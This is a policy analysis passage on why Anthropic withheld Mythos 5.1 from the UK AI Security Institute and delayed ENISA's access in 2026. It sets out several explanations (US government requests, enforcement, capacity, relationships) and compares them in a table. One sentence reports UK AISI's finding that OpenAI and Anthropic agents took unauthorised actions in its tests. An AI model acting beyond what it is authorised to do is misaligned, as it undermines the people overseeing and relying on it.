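It is harder to say how much Washington contributed to ENISA's wait. TNW's report that the controls ended in July mentions only Fable 5, so limits on sharing Mythos 5 abroad may have lasted longer. The talks that Pisonero Hernández reported also covered secure handling, but that does not fully explain who got access first. More than 100 American companies and institutions had Mythos 5 by late June, and ENISA, with about 100 staff, was not obviously a greater risk than all of them together.

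ENISA's access became public in September, after the AI Office had gained its enforcement powers on 2 August. On a simple reading of the enforcement explanation, Anthropic should have grown more cautious after that date, but it did not. The threat of compulsion may have helped ENISA get access, but Washington had also eased its restrictions and ENISA had had time to prepare. These changes all came within a few weeks, so the order of events does little to identify the cause.

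### Why UK AISI did not get Mythos 5.1

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September. The Financial Times reported that the company had not given the model to UK AISI beforehand, although comparable American organisations had received it. According to TNW, the newspaper described this as the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before launch.

The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, confirmed the lack of access in a letter to Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee. He wrote that Anthropic had made clear that "no organisations outside of the US had access to the model", according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. The letter is the best on-record evidence about the refusal, and it matches a Bloomberg report, cited by TNW, that ENISA did not have Mythos 5.1.

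Enforcement cannot explain why Anthropic withheld a model from a body that has no power to fine it. Three of the rival explanations do badly here too:

- Secure handling is an unlikely reason, because the institute had already tested the Mythos preview, Mythos 5 and Fable 5.
- The institute had plenty of capacity. Its annual budget is about £66 million, according to Reporter.gr's *ΗΠΑ*, a Greek report, and Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, said it had more capacity overall than CAISI.
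- The institute also had a longer relationship with Anthropic than any other foreign public tester is known to have had.

Commentators suggested other motives. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, argued that the US government increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset and could see a British-led network of institutes as an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. Preston Byrne, an American lawyer, blamed Britain's regulation of online speech. Neither claimed to know what Anthropic had decided or why.

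Anthropic might also have resented criticism from UK AISI, which had reported in August that agents from OpenAI and Anthropic took unauthorised actions in its tests. A public report can embarrass a company even when the tester cannot fine it. But UK AISI criticised OpenAI's agents too, and OpenAI still let the institute test GPT-6 Astra before release.

### The September request and the October reversal

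On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched two more GPT-6 models, Sol and Luna. Politico then reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share their newest models with UK AISI until American authorities had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates American cybersecurity policy.

A senior American official, whom Politico did not name, explained that the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners, according to Mint. The official also pointed out that the developers were American and said "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out".

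An unnamed British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. OpenAI declined to comment. The evidence for the request is fairly good because officials from both governments confirmed it, though neither spoke on the record.

The request may also explain the refusal of Mythos 5.1 three weeks earlier, but this is less certain. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* states that the request was the reason. Mint wrote only that Anthropic "appears to have followed" the request. According to Reporter.gr, Anthropic said it had first made Mythos 5.1 available only to organisations based in the United States and was working with the American government to widen access. This suggests that the government had some say in who received the model, but does not confirm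 that it told Anthropic to refuse UK AISI.

UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release at the beginning of September, even though the American official said the policy applied to every new frontier model. Both could be true if American testers had finished with Astra first, because the reported request concerned the order of testing, not a permanent ban. Business Standard called the request a change of policy. If the request was new in September, it may instead have come too late to apply to Astra.

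In October the White House reversed its position after lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, The Telegraph reported, according to LBC. Narayan said that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon, and could continue to do so "as a consequence of the conversations we've had", The Indian Express reported. He did not describe this as a reversal, and ministers had never confirmed a wider loss of access.

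The only model Narayan named came from Google, so his statement does not prove that UK AISI received the OpenAI and Anthropic models that, according to Politico, Washington had asked the companies to hold back. But he attributed the institute's access to talks with the American government. The institute's powers did not change during those weeks, and the only relevant change known is in American policy.

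The American official's reason would apply to EU bodies too, because they are also foreign. So from September, a developer could have had a reason besides fear of enforcement to withhold an unreleased model from the AI Office, and that reason would have been enough even if the Office had promised never to fine anyone.

After the dispute over Google's fine, the Trump administration might also want to keep American models away from a European regulator that fines American companies. No official appears to have given this as a reason.

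### The explanations set against the cases

In the table, "fits" means that an explanation predicts what happened, "conflicts" means that it predicts something else, and "neutral" means that it predicts nothing. The first row covers the period before the dispute over Mythos, when American control explains least.

| Case | Enforcement | US control | Secure handling | Testing capacity | Relationships | Main complication |
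|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 to early 2026: UK AISI tests over 30 models, the AI Office none that is known | Fits | Neutral | Neutral | Fits | Fits | The Office may not have asked |
| April 2026: UK AISI is the only foreign body to assess Mythos | Conflicts | Partly fits | Partly fits | Neutral | Fits | Other institutes may not have asked |
| May: OpenAI makes the Commission an offer, Anthropic does not | Conflicts | Fits | Neutral | Conflicts | Neutral | Different models and different relations with Washington |
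| June: Anthropic offers Mythos to ENISA | Fits | Neutral | Neutral | Neutral | Neutral | ENISA is the natural user of a hacking model |
| June to September: ENISA waits for access | Conflicts | Fits | Fits | Fits | Neutral | Several causes of delay at once |
| September: ENISA's access follows the AI Office's new powers | Neutral | Fits | Fits | Fits | Neutral | The powers may encourage cooperation |
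| September: UK AISI tests GPT-6 Astra early | Fits | Neutral | Fits | Fits | Fits | American testers may have gone first |
| September: Anthropic withholds Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI | Conflicts | Fits | Conflicts | Conflicts | Conflicts | Anthropic has not said that Washington asked it to |
| October: UK AISI's access reportedly returns | Neutral | Fits | Neutral | Neutral | Neutral | The reversal rests on one newspaper's report |

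American control fits the most rows in the table, but the rows should not be weighted equally. Six of the nine concern Mythos, whose developer, Anthropic, was in an unusually bitter dispute with the American government. The first row covers about two years and dozens of models from several developers, while the other eight cover seven months in which the American government repeatedly intervened. If the table had a separate row for each model released in 2024 and 2025, American control would look much less important, but the table still would not show whether enforcement, capacity or relationships explained the difference.
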